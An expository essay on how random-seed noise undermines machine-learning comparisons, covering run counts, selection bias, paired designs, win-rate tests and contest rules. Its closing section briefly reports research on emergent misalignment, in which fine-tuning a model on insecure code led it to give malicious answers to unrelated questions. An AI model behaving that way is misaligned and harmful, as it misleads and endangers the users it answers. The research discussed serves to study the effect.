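People are vulnerable to the same process, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe in unusual detail how it happened to them. They wanted language models to reason in Greek so that Greek speakers could follow and check the reasoning. They fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on about 118,000 examples, half of which contained written-out reasoning. They did much of the development on Alibaba's Qwen model. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 77.2 on a test of 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics,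 common sense and logic. The best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5.

For several weeks they treated the lack of improvement as a problem with the training data and built five more sets of data to fix it. They compared data sets, ways of selecting examples and training schedules, and interpreted the differences in score. Then they retrained one version with three seeds, changing nothing else:

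| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. The low score came mostly from the logic questions, and in that run the model also failed much more often to give its answer in the requested format. Three runs are too few to tell whether the low score is an occasional failure or one end of a continuous range.

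The seeds barely affected what the project had set out to change. None of 1,000 reasoning texts was in Greek before fine-tuning, but between 97 and 99% were afterwards in every version the team measured. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that a share so close to the maximum has little room to vary, so the length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability. It fell from a typical 1,010 words in the original model to between 132 and 152 words across the three seeds. The drop was more than 850 words and the seeds differed by at most 20, so a single run would have shown the effect clearly. The three runs were therefore enough to support a conclusion about length, but they could not support one about a three-point difference in accuracy.

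One of the study's replacement conclusions has the same weakness as the earlier ones. The team expected the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning to beat a random selection by more than two points. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and the study concludes that selecting data has no effect. If each score comes from one run and σ is 4.4, the true difference could be about 12 points in either direction.

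One accuracy difference had stronger support because it came from many separately trained models. Six models trained only on examples with reasoning averaged 73.6, and nine that went through a second phase with ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. The model from the first group scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. If the group labels made no difference, shuffling them would give a gap this large with a probability of 0.0008. But the groups also used different versions of the data. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled labels only among models trained on the same version, the probability rose to 0.125, and with so few possible shuffles it could not have fallen below 0.0625.

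They advise measuring seed noise before running ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a recipe to see what it contributes.

### An unlucky baseline

Giles Thomas describes a similar check on a smaller project in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*. Thomas had trained a language model with 163 million weights and then tested eight changes, with one run each, against a single baseline run. Six seemed to help, but the gains were small, so Thomas paid for seven more baseline runs at over $50 each.

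The first baseline rerun used the original seed on a different machine more than a month later and produced exactly the same weights. The other six used different seeds for the initial weights, for the rest of training, or for both. Their losses ranged from 3.654 to 3.681, all lower than the original baseline's 3.692. The original seed happened to give a high loss, which made every change look better than it was. A change that did nothing would have appeared to improve the loss by about 0.020 on average.

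The table compares each change with the original baseline and with the average of all seven seed combinations, 3.674.

| Change | Loss | Gain over the original baseline | Gain over the seven-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled learning rate | 3.602 | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| No dropout | 3.641 | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| GPT-2's weight decay | 3.643 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Extra bias terms in attention | 3.669 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
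| Gradient clipping | 3.678 | 0.014 | −0.004 |
| Higher numerical precision | 3.679 | 0.013 | −0.005 |
| A different weight decay | 3.867 | −0.175 | −0.193 |
| Weight tying | 3.874 | −0.182 | −0.200 |

The seven losses have a standard deviation of 0.012. The result for the learning-rate schedule is far outside that spread, and so are the results for the two changes that made the model worse. The results for removing dropout and using GPT-2's weight decay are each about two and a half standard deviations from the average, which is borderline with so few runs. The other three gains are too small to distinguish from the variation among the seven runs.

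Thomas judged the changes more favourably. Most of them kept the baseline's initial weights, so Thomas compared these only with the three baseline runs that had the same weights. Those runs differed little, and the new weight decay, the learning-rate schedule and the removal of dropout all did clearly better. This is a sound way to remove part of the noise, and it supports the claim that these changes helped from those initial weights, but nobody tried them from others.

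Thomas also concluded that most of the noise comes from the initial weights, but the data do not show this. The post gives standard deviations of 0.0087 when only the later randomness varied and 0.0121 when only the weights did, but Thomas apparently forgot to divide the sums of squares by the number of runs. The sample standard deviations are 0.006 and 0.009. With three runs in each group, a difference of that size would not be unusual even if both sources were equally noisy.

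### Tuning seeds and fresh seeds

Using several seeds during tuning reduces selection bias but does not remove it. If a researcher tries 100 equally good settings with three seeds each and picks the one with the best average, the noise in each average is σ/√3, and the winner's average is about 1.4σ too high. Three runs in a table may therefore be no more trustworthy than one if the researcher used those same runs to select the setting.

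In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, so a search can fit its settings to those seeds. For example, a setting that suits seeds 1, 2 and 3 may do no better than its rivals on seeds 4 to 13. Eimer et al. recommend keeping tuning seeds separate from test seeds, much as researchers already separate training data from test data.

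Patterson and colleagues build the separation into a two-stage procedure for comparing algorithms:

1. Choose a range of settings for each algorithm, run every setting several times and pick the best. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, widen the range and search again.
2. Run each algorithm with its chosen setting, calculate confidence intervals, and add runs if the intervals are too wide to answer the question.

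The second stage removes selection bias if it uses fresh seeds and the researcher reports only those runs. The winning recipe will usually score lower in the second stage than in the first, even if it is the best one. This drop is expected and does not mean that the replication has failed.

Adding the winning run to the average brings back part of the bias. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that learns from its own mistakes to detect faked medical images. Its best configuration scored 87.0, then 76.5 and 74.5 in two repeats with new learning sequences. The paper averages all three to get 79.3 and concludes that the configuration is no better than a control that learned nothing. But the repeats were run because of the 87.0, and the two repeats alone average 75.5, about four points below the control. Another configuration scored 86.5 and 81.5, and the paper calls its 4.5-point lead over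 the control genuine, although two runs are weak evidence for that claim.

Repeating a run with a new seed can also turn a gain into a loss. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested ways for a language model to train on its own answers. One method, based on majority votes among those answers, raised accuracy by 4.0 points with the first seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the next two. Another method, STaR, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with all three seeds. With only the first seed, both methods would have looked like improvements.

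The two stages also suit automated research, because an agent can try far more variants than a person. Shin (2026) adapted an agent loop to search for better ways of combining economic forecasts, and added a separate evaluation on held-out data after the search.

Some agents measure seed noise without being told to. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete in a training speedrun and gave them an estimate of the seed noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself, and these attempts were concentrated at the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered that the same recipe and seed gave slightly different losses because of the GPUs. Measuring the noise may not have caused the better results, since more capable agents may be both better at the task and more likely to check.

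Fresh seeds give an unbiased score only if the researcher has made her final choice before running them. If she takes ten equally good finalists into the second stage, runs each ten times and reports the best average, she is selecting again. Each average has a standard deviation of σ/√10, so the best one is expected to exceed the finalists' true mean by about 0.5σ. She can correct for having several finalists, or run the winner again on seeds that none of them has used.

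### The case for one run per idea

Not every idea needs ten runs, because single runs are an efficient way to choose which ideas to test further. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas and enough compute for 200 runs. Five of the ideas improve the score by 2σ each, and the other 95 do nothing, but she doesn't know which are which. If she picks 20 ideas at random and runs each ten times, she will measure them precisely, but on average only one of the five good ideas will be among them. If she instead runs all 100 once and then gives the ten highest scorers ten fresh runs each, on average between three and four of the good ideas will reach the second stage, where ten runs easily separate them from the rest.

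The advantage of screening depends on the size of the effects. If the five good ideas each improve the score by only 0.5σ, the ten highest scorers will contain about one of them, compared with an average of 0.5 if she had drawn the ten at random. Screening then discards most of the good ideas. A low score in a single run is a reason to set an idea aside, but it isn't enough evidence for a paper to list that idea under "things that did not work".

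Accepting some useless changes may also do little harm when the aim is a better system. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compared rules for accepting an agent's changes to itself, using 30 seeds. A simple rule, picking whichever change scored best, improved the final system by 7.04 points on average, and the paper's own more careful rule improved it by 7.02. A very strict statistical correction improved it by only 2.35 because it rejected too many real improvements. On three of the seeds, the simple rule accepted 35 changes, six of them false improvements, while the careful rule accepted ten, none of them false. Either rule would have suited someone who wanted only the finished system, but someone using the simple rule to learn which changes worked would have been wrong about roughly a sixth of those it accepted.

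Hu and Tang likewise found that choosing a candidate on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half did not produce better final systems than accepting any improvement. The questions used for confirmation could have made the original choice more accurate. To report the gain, they suggest scoring only the starting and final versions on 64 questions that the loop has never used. This removes the average bias, but any one estimate is still off by about six points.

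False improvements do more harm when they slow training, make it less stable or complicate later work. They also matter more once the real gains have run out. *Regimes* (2026) describes an automated loop that improves a system for answering questions about long conversations. In one run, the system already scored 0.88 at the start, and the loop accepted five changes in a row. The middle ones were real improvements, but the last two were no better than chance and brought the total gain back down to 0.01. The paper proposes stopping the loop when new gains no longer exceed the noise.

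Single-run screening therefore works best when the researcher has already measured σ on the baseline, hopes for effects at least about as large as σ, and can easily undo a mistake. She also needs to record everything she tries, because the size of the selection bias depends on the number of attempts. Reporting that "we kept this change after one run, as one of 20 kept out of 126 tried" gives readers the information they need to judge the result, which "we found that this change helps" omits.

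## How many seeds a comparison needs

Once a researcher has settled on two final recipes, the number of fresh runs each needs depends on the size of the advantage she wants to detect relative to the seed noise. Detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many runs.

### From noise and effect size to a number of runs

Suppose she runs each recipe *n* times, the runs are independent, and both recipes have seed noise σ.

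1. The average of *n* runs has variance σ²/n, so the gap between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
2. If the recipes are equally good, the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in one direction or the other 5% of the time. A test at the usual level reports a difference beyond that point.
3. If A's true advantage is Δ, the observed gap follows a bell curve centred on Δ. For 80% of that curve to lie beyond the threshold, Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above it.
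4. Δ must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n). Solving for *n* gives

n ≈ 2 · [ (z₁₋α/₂ + z_power) · σ / Δ ]²

Here α is the significance level, z₁₋α/₂ is 1.96 for a 5% test, and z_power is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, *n* is about 15.7 · (σ/Δ)² runs of each recipe. The table gives *n* for the two text classifiers, using the minimum seed noise calculated for network A and the much larger spread of the three Greek runs.

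| True advantage to detect (points) | Runs of each recipe if σ is 1.1 | Runs of each recipe if σ is 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 76 |
| 1 | 19 | 304 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 1,216 |

These numbers apply only if she already knows σ. If she has to estimate it from the same runs, she needs about one more run of each recipe.

The smallest advantage that would change what she does next is a better choice for Δ than the six-point gap from development, which may be partly luck. If σ is 4.4 and the true advantage is three points, a comparison with nine runs of each recipe has only a 30% chance of detecting it. The gap has to exceed 4.1 points to be significant, so any advantage it does detect will be exaggerated.

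The formula is too optimistic when a researcher tests many differences at once or adds runs until the result becomes significant, and both habits are common. The simplest way to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% across ten comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for each test to 0.5%. This raises the 15.7 in the formula to 26.6, so each comparison needs 70% more runs. If a researcher instead tests after every five runs, up to 25, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, two equally good recipes will appear to differ about 14% of the time. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this second problem.

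### Running the recipes in pairs

She can often save runs by giving both recipes the same random choices. In run 1, A and B share one division of the data into training and test sets, in run 2 they share another, and she analyses the differences within pairs, where the effect of an easy or hard test set largely cancels out. With a correlation of ρ between the paired scores, the variance of one difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs becomes

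n ≈ 2(1 − ρ) · [ (z₁₋α/₂ + z_power) · σ / Δ ]²

To detect a one-point advantage when the standard deviation across seeds (σ) is 1.1 points, a researcher needs 19 runs of each recipe without pairing. With pairing, she needs 10 pairs if the correlation between paired runs (ρ) is 0.5, and 4 pairs if it is 0.8. She needs about two more pairs if she also estimates the noise from them.

How much pairing helps depends on what the shared seed controls. Krishnamachari compares two rules for ordering jobs on a simulated computer, where one seed gives both rules the same jobs arriving at the same times, so a busy stretch slows both and largely cancels out. Sharing a seed may help much less in neural network training. Networks A and B have different architectures, so they cannot start from the same weights. A slight change to even one initial weight altered almost as many of the image classifier's predictions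 as a new seed did, which suggests that two different recipes would soon lose any similarity they started with. Sharing data splits is more promising, since the split was the largest source of variance in the five tasks Bouthillier and colleagues studied.

They recommend pairing even in doubtful cases, because it does no harm if the scores turn out to be unrelated. That is nearly true with 30 runs but not with three. Three pairs give only three differences for estimating the noise, while three unpaired runs of each recipe give six scores. Pairing therefore narrows the interval for the difference only if ρ, the correlation between paired scores, is above about 0.58. With ten runs of each recipe, ρ has to exceed only 0.14.

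Their appendix also overstates the benefit of pairing. It gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B, which is 2σ when both recipes have the same noise. The correct value in that case is 1.41σ.

### What two, three or five runs can show

The formula can require more runs than a project can carry out, and many papers report only two, three or five. With so few runs, the researcher estimates the mean poorly and the noise even more poorly. The table shows how uncertain both estimates are for normally distributed scores, where *s* is the standard deviation she calculates from her runs.

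| Runs | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Interval extends either side of the mean by | True σ may lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0*s* | 0.45*s* and 32*s* |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5*s* | 0.52*s* and 6.3*s* |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2*s* | 0.60*s* and 2.9*s* |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.72*s* | 0.69*s* and 1.8*s* |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.37*s* | 0.80*s* and 1.3*s* |

The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in *s*. It is so large for two runs because two scores are often close by chance. Two of the three Greek runs scored 76.2 and 76.4. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had stopped there, *s* would have been 0.14, and an interval using 1.96 would have run from 76.1 to 76.5. The correct multiplier gives 75.0 to 77.6, which still excludes 73.8, the average of all three runs.

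Researchers who calculate 95% confidence intervals using 1.96 standard errors, regardless of the number of runs, get intervals that contain the true mean only 70% of the time with two runs, 81% with three and 88% with five. Many graphs show error bars of one standard error, which contain the true mean 58% of the time with three runs.

Three pilot runs can show that seed noise is a problem, but they leave σ too uncertain to plan how many runs a comparison needs. The three Greek runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the true σ could be anywhere from 2.3 to about 28 points. By the formula, detecting a six-point advantage could then take as few as 3 runs of each recipe or as many as 332.

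### How reinforcement learning researchers confronted the problem

Much of the early work on seed counts came from reinforcement learning, where scores vary a great deal between runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) listed the number of runs behind the results in seven influential papers. One paper used three runs, three papers used five, and one used between three and nine. The other two reported only their best few runs.

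They then trained the TRPO algorithm ten times to make a simulated two-legged animal run, changing only the seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average progress. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the paper reports a t-test with t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

That p-value is hard to interpret because it comes from averaging t-tests along the whole training curve rather than from comparing the ten final scores. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, which is five times 0.0016. The team also made such splits for a second algorithm and a second task, and the main text shows the one for the running animal. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can differ greatly when only the seed changes, but not how often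 this happens.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer measured how often statistical tests give false alarms. They first showed that five runs of one program could appear to outperform five more runs of the same program, with a p-value of 0.031. They then took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test found a difference. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different amounts of noise, did so slightly more than 5% of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing from the observed scores, gave false alarms about 10% of the time with five runs per group. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

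Their second example shows the opposite error, missing a real difference. They compared two versions of the DDPG algorithm, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. With five runs each, the average rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, and the t-test gave p = 0.10. If the true difference was as large as the observed one, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs each and 19% of the time with ten. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the test gave p = 0.0037.

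These miss rates are for a one-sided test, which tests for an advantage in only one direction. The two-sided formula gives 12 runs in this example, or 13 when σ must be estimated from the same runs. Colas and colleagues also used the gap they had just observed as the true difference, so their plan depends on chance variation in the first five runs.

They did examine the danger of underestimating the noise in a pilot study. With five pilot runs, *s* can easily be 40% too low. A researcher who wants to detect an advantage of 0.9σ would then plan 7 runs of each recipe when she needs 17, and would miss the advantage more than half the time. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a final sample somewhat larger than the formula gives.

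Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, accepted that most groups would keep using only a few runs. On a standard set of Atari games, they found that conclusions based on average scores alone often differed from those of a fuller statistical analysis. They argued that papers should report an interval for the overall score across all games instead of a single number. They also proposed the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and so is less affected by a few extreme runs.

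### Advice and practice in 2026

Krishnamachari recommends at least 10 seeds for most experiments, considers 30 comfortable, and asks for substantially more when the claim is about rare extremes, such as the slowest 1% of response times. By the formula, 10 runs of each recipe give 80% power to detect an advantage of about 1.25σ, and 30 runs give the same power for about 0.72σ. These seed counts are therefore enough when the difference is about as large as the seed noise, but not when it is a quarter of that size.

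The guide also changes the order in which researchers should report results, starting with the size of the difference in ordinary units, then the percentage change, a confidence interval, the conditions in which the result holds, and finally the p-value. A reader who knows only that p is below 0.001 can't tell whether the improvement is 30% or 0.3%.

A claim that two recipes are equally good needs a different calculation. Krishnamachari advises choosing a margin in advance, such as two points, and claiming equivalence only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within it. If the recipes are equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 21 · (σ/margin)² runs of each, a third more than detecting a difference the size of the margin. With σ at 1.1 and a margin of one point, that is 26 runs of each recipe.

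The number of seeds used in practice varies widely. Among the 2026 studies described so far, *Phantom Gains* used three, Le and Cao used ten, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* used 30. Three remains common for language models, although three runs per recipe give 80% power only when the advantage is more than twice the seed noise.

### Testing how often one recipe wins

The gap between two recipes' average scores doesn't directly give the probability that new recipe A will beat recipe B in a single training run. Bouthillier and colleagues propose testing that probability, which they write as P(A > B). It is 50% for two equally good recipes. If both recipes' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, it reaches 75% when A's average is about 0.95σ higher than B's.

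1. Train A and B in pairs, with a new data split and new seeds for each pair, and count the share of pairs in which A scores higher.
2. Draw the same number of pairs at random from the results, allowing repeats, and calculate the share again. Repeat this many times.
3. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these shares as the confidence interval.
4. If the interval reaches down to 50% or below, draw no conclusion.
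5. If its upper end is at or below 75%, treat any advantage as too small to matter.
6. If the lower end is above 50% and the upper end above 75%, conclude that A is better.

If A wins 21 of 29 pairs (72%), the interval runs from about 55% to 86%, so A is better by this test. If A wins 7 of 10 pairs, the interval runs from 40% to 100% and the test is inconclusive. A positive result shows that the data are compatible with A winning at least 75% of the time, but does not prove that it does.

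Bouthillier and colleagues chose a 75% win rate because it separated ordinary fluctuations from typical published improvements in their five tasks. They calculate that 29 runs of each recipe would limit both false positives and misses to 5% at this win rate. Detecting a recipe that wins only 55% of the time would take more than 700 runs of each.

They compared the test with common practice in a simulation, using noise levels measured on the five tasks. They varied how often A truly beat B, then applied the test and two other rules. Both of those rules declared A better if it led by about 2σ, the average size of a published improvement. One used a single run of each recipe, and the other used averages over 50 runs.

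| Rule | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, lead of 2σ | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs each, lead of 2σ | under 5% | about 90% |
| P(A > B) test with 50 runs each | about 5% | about 30% |

The single-run rule does badly because the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. If a recipe's true advantage is 0.95σ, noise must add at least 1.05σ for the observed gap to reach 2σ, which happens less than a quarter of the time.

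Averaging 50 runs misses even more improvements because the threshold stays fixed at 2σ. The averages are so precise that A almost never leads by 2σ unless its true advantage is about that large, which would mean winning 92% of the time. Adding more runs doesn't help smaller improvements pass. A t-test avoids this problem by lowering the threshold as the number of runs grows. The difference between 75% and 30% therefore reflects both the extra runs and the better rule, not any special advantage of counting wins.

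In simulation, the test still missed about 30% of improvements with 50 runs, so the planned figure of 29 is best treated as a minimum. Part of the gap may arise because the planning formula assumes a test that compares every run of A with every run of B, while the procedure compares only matched pairs and so uses less of the data.

A recipe that usually wins but occasionally collapses can also pass this test despite a lower average, because the test counts wins rather than comparing averages.

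### Rules that competitions enforce

Some competitions require repeated runs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* describes the NanoGPT speedrun as a contest to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time. Participants modify a shared program and try to reach a loss of 3.28 nats faster than the current record. As of early 2025, the rules in *modded nanogpt* require a participant's runs to have an average loss of at most 3.28, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01.

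This test compares one recipe with a fixed target, so it has only one set of runs contributing noise, where a comparison of two recipes would have two. The average must be below the target by a margin that shrinks as the number of runs grows. If single runs vary by 0.0014 nats, four runs must average about 0.0032 below the target and eight runs about 0.0015 below it. A participant who submits more runs can therefore stop training slightly earlier. Repeats also take little time, since the record in February 2025 was just under three minutes.

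*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), one participant's account, describes a team that tried each idea once and dropped about a third of them because they were clearly worse. One change crashed the training with every starting setting they tried, and another ran 15% faster but finished 0.04 nats above the target. The remaining ideas got eight runs each. The account puts the noise at about 0.0014 nats and treats any smaller effect as undetectable. If 0.0014 is the noise of a single run, this threshold agrees with the theory, because the gap between two eight-run averages becomes significant at 0.98σ. If it is the noise of an eight-run average, the threshold should be nearly three times as high. In either case, one run is enough to detect the 0.04-nat miss.

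In OpenAI's 2026 contest Parameter Golf, participants had ten minutes on eight processors to train a language model that, together with its code, fitted into 16 megabytes. The contest's documentation page *record submissions* sets a stricter rule, requiring a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the improvement is that large. Changes that only speed up the program, without altering the learning, are exempt from the statistical requirement.

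The minimum gain makes it harder for useless changes to pass. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. If all of them had been useless and the rule had required only some improvement at p < 0.01, about 20 would have passed by chance. With the minimum gain, a useless change has to appear better by 0.005 nats and also pass the statistical test. If we treat the old record as a fixed number, a participant with three runs needs an average gain that exceeds 0.005 nats by four times the standard deviation of those runs, while one with ten runs needs to exceed it by only 0.9 times.

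A significance test can't detect whether someone tried a hundred seeds and submitted the best five. The contest's rules allow participants to tune settings over many runs, but those who search for lucky seeds may be disqualified. OpenAI reports that it independently reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard and checked that each was a record when submitted, but rerunning a submission guards against lucky seeds only if the rerun uses new seeds.

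### When a run is too expensive to repeat

All of this assumes that the researcher can train a model again. Training the largest language models takes thousands of processors for weeks, so it is impractical to train 19 copies of each of two recipes to confirm a one-point gain. A strict requirement for repeated runs would keep results about the most capable systems out of the literature, or limit the field to the few organisations that could pay for them. This is a sound argument against requiring repeated runs for publication, but the result of an expensive run still depends on the seed, so researchers have looked for other ways to reduce the uncertainty.

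One option is to repeat only the recipe that takes less compute, which is often the old one. The gap between one new run and a precisely known baseline has a standard deviation of σ instead of 1.41σ, so the significance threshold falls from 2.8σ to about 2σ. The threshold is somewhat higher with a finite number of baseline runs. For Giles Thomas's seven, it is a difference in loss of about 0.031, almost exactly the gain from two of the changes. This assumes that the new recipe is as stable as the old one, which a single run can't confirm.

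Researchers can also test the idea on smaller models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with a tenth of each needs about 1% as much. With the compute for one large run of each recipe, a laboratory could train 100 small models with each, and the smallest advantage it could reliably detect would fall from 4σ to 0.4σ. However, this establishes the advantage only for small models, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The noise can also change with size, as it did between BERT-base and BERT-large. Repeating the comparison at two or three sizes shows whether the advantage shrinks as models grow, and a single large run can then check whether the trend continues.

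A third approach is to repeat only part of the training, as Zhao and colleagues did with the Qwen models. Bouthillier and colleagues similarly started every BERT run from the same published model and randomised only the final classification layer. They note that BERT's original training also depends on random choices, which they did not study because of the time and resources required. Partial repeats therefore miss any variation from the training that all the runs share. A large spread indicates a problem, but a small spread doesn't prove that full retraining would give similar results.

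Reducing the noise in the measurement may take less compute than adding runs. The number of runs needed is proportional to σ squared, so halving σ cuts it to a quarter. If network A's seed noise comes only from the limited size of the test set, using four times as many texts would halve the noise and cut the runs needed to detect a one-point advantage from 19 to 5. Loss is often much less noisy than accuracy, which is one reason the speedrun can detect differences of less than a tenth of a percent with a few runs. But extra test items won't reduce noise that comes from real differences in quality between the trained networks, and a small improvement in loss does not guarantee better performance on the task people care about.

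Finally, a laboratory can limit its claim to the model it has trained. Bouthillier and colleagues exclude this case from their method because the test data are then the only remaining source of variation. A laboratory that says "this model scored three points higher than our previous one on these 5,000 questions" needs an error bar for the questions but no second training run. If it says "our new training method adds three points" after one run of each method, the claim holds up only if σ is below about 1.1 points, and σ has to be estimated from other runs.

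## When a qualitative pattern counts as established

A laboratory that cannot afford the runs behind "our new training method adds three points" might write instead that the method helps. That sentence contains no number, so it looks like a safer claim. A finding stated without a magnitude is a *qualitative pattern*. The common kinds are:

- An *ordering* ranks recipes, for example A above C above B.
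- The *sign of an effect* is its direction, for example that removing dropout lowers the loss.
- A *curve shape* describes how one quantity changes with another, for example accuracy that rises with network size and then levels off.
- The *presence of a behaviour* means that a trained model does something at all, such as giving harmful advice.
- An *internal mechanism* is the procedure a network uses to reach its answers.

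### Dropping the number does not remove the noise

Suppose recipe A's true advantage over recipe B is σ, the standard deviation of a single run's score across seeds. If a researcher runs each recipe once, B will still score higher 24% of the time. If the true advantage is half of σ, B will score higher 36% of the time. Papers that report only which recipe scored higher will get the direction wrong at these rates.

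Longer orderings are more likely to be wrong because every adjacent pair has to be in the right order. If three recipes are spaced one σ apart and each has one run, the scores fall in the correct order only 54% of the time.

Seed noise alone can also produce a tidy curve. Suppose network size has no effect on a score, and a researcher trains one network at each of four sizes. The four scores are equally likely to fall in any of 24 orders. In 14 of these (58%), the points form a steady rise, a steady fall, a single peak or a single dip, and she could probably think of an explanation for any of them. With five sizes, the share is 25%. Seed noise can also produce a sudden jump with scale when scores from different seeds cluster into separate groups.

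Repeating the whole curve with new seeds directly tests whether a qualitative pattern holds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks how a language model's internal structure develops during training, using four seeds. The overall shape of the curves was fairly consistent across the seeds, with the largest differences after the curves fan out from each other. The paper covers the first seed in detail and gives only partial results for the other three, so some of the finer detail is based on a single model.

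Leaving out the size of an effect can even weaken a claim. In the earlier example of training on an artificial language before ordinary text, the average score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds. If the method did nothing, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the direction alone is poor evidence. But the gains are large compared with the differences between them, and a t-test on the three values gives a p-value of about 0.001 if such gains are roughly normally distributed.

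### Winners that change with the seed

Benchmarks usually produce rankings. In the audit described earlier, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin scored four autoencoder variants on 34 measures. On nine of those measures, a different variant won with each of the three training seeds.

Chance alone would produce slightly more disagreement than this. If each seed's winner were random, the probability of three different winners would be (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 37.5%, which is about 13 of the 34 measures. Chanin gives the same probability and treats the nine measures as an illustration, not as separate evidence that the benchmark is noisy.

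Splitting up the variance gives better evidence. The choice of variant explained more than a fifth of the variation in scores on only seven of the 34 measures, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand tries. The remaining variation came from the training seed and from fluctuations during training. Running most of these measures once, on similar autoencoders, would reveal little about which variant is best.

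Some orderings held across all three seeds. Nine measures each had the same winner every time, compared with about two expected by chance. Four basic measures, including the error in reconstructing the language model's activity, each gave the same full ranking of the four variants with every seed. Three random rankings would all match once in 576 tries. These four measures all score the same twelve autoencoders, so their results are not four independent confirmations.

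A result can hold across seeds and still come from a bad measure. One version of a test called targeted probe perturbation deletes the 500 features most closely tied to a category and checks whether this harms recognition of that category more than of others. The winner was the same with every seed, but scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using the test at all.

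### What k runs out of n can show

For a pattern that a run either shows or does not show, the natural summary is a count. If the prevalence is *p*, the probability that all *n* independent runs show the pattern is pⁿ. The lowest prevalence that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

This bound is one-sided because the only question is how low the prevalence could be, so it is slightly higher than the lower end of a two-sided interval. The table also gives the bound when one run does not show the pattern.

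| Runs | Lower bound if every run shows the pattern | Lower bound if all but one do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |

Even if three out of three runs show a pattern, most runs of the recipe might not. To establish with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs show it, a researcher needs to see it in 29 out of 29 runs, or 45 out of 46.

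The run in which a researcher first noticed a pattern does not belong in the count, because she would not have tested for the pattern if that run had not shown it. If she then sees it in both of the next two runs, her evidence about prevalence is two out of two, not three out of three, and the lower bound is 22%.

To test the sign of an effect, a researcher can run recipes A and B in pairs, with one seed per pair, and count how often A wins. If the recipes are equally good, the probability that all *n* pairs go the same way is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 0.06 for five pairs, which misses the usual 5% level, and 0.03 for six. If one pair goes the other way, the researcher needs nine pairs in total to reach that level. This *sign test* makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it only shows that A wins more than half the time. Six wins out of six are still compatible with a recipe that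 wins 61% of the time.

A count also leaves out how clear each case is. Counting the three reseeded models that reasoned in Greek shows only that the prevalence is above 37%, even though the change from the original model was far larger than any difference between the seeds.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. In a follow-up post, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, two of them warn that the size of the effect differs between models fine-tuned identically except for the seed. They recommend training "at least a couple models for every training setup".

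Two models can show that the seed matters, but they are too few to show that one data set causes more misalignment than another. Even if both models show the effect, the lower bound on its prevalence is only 22%.

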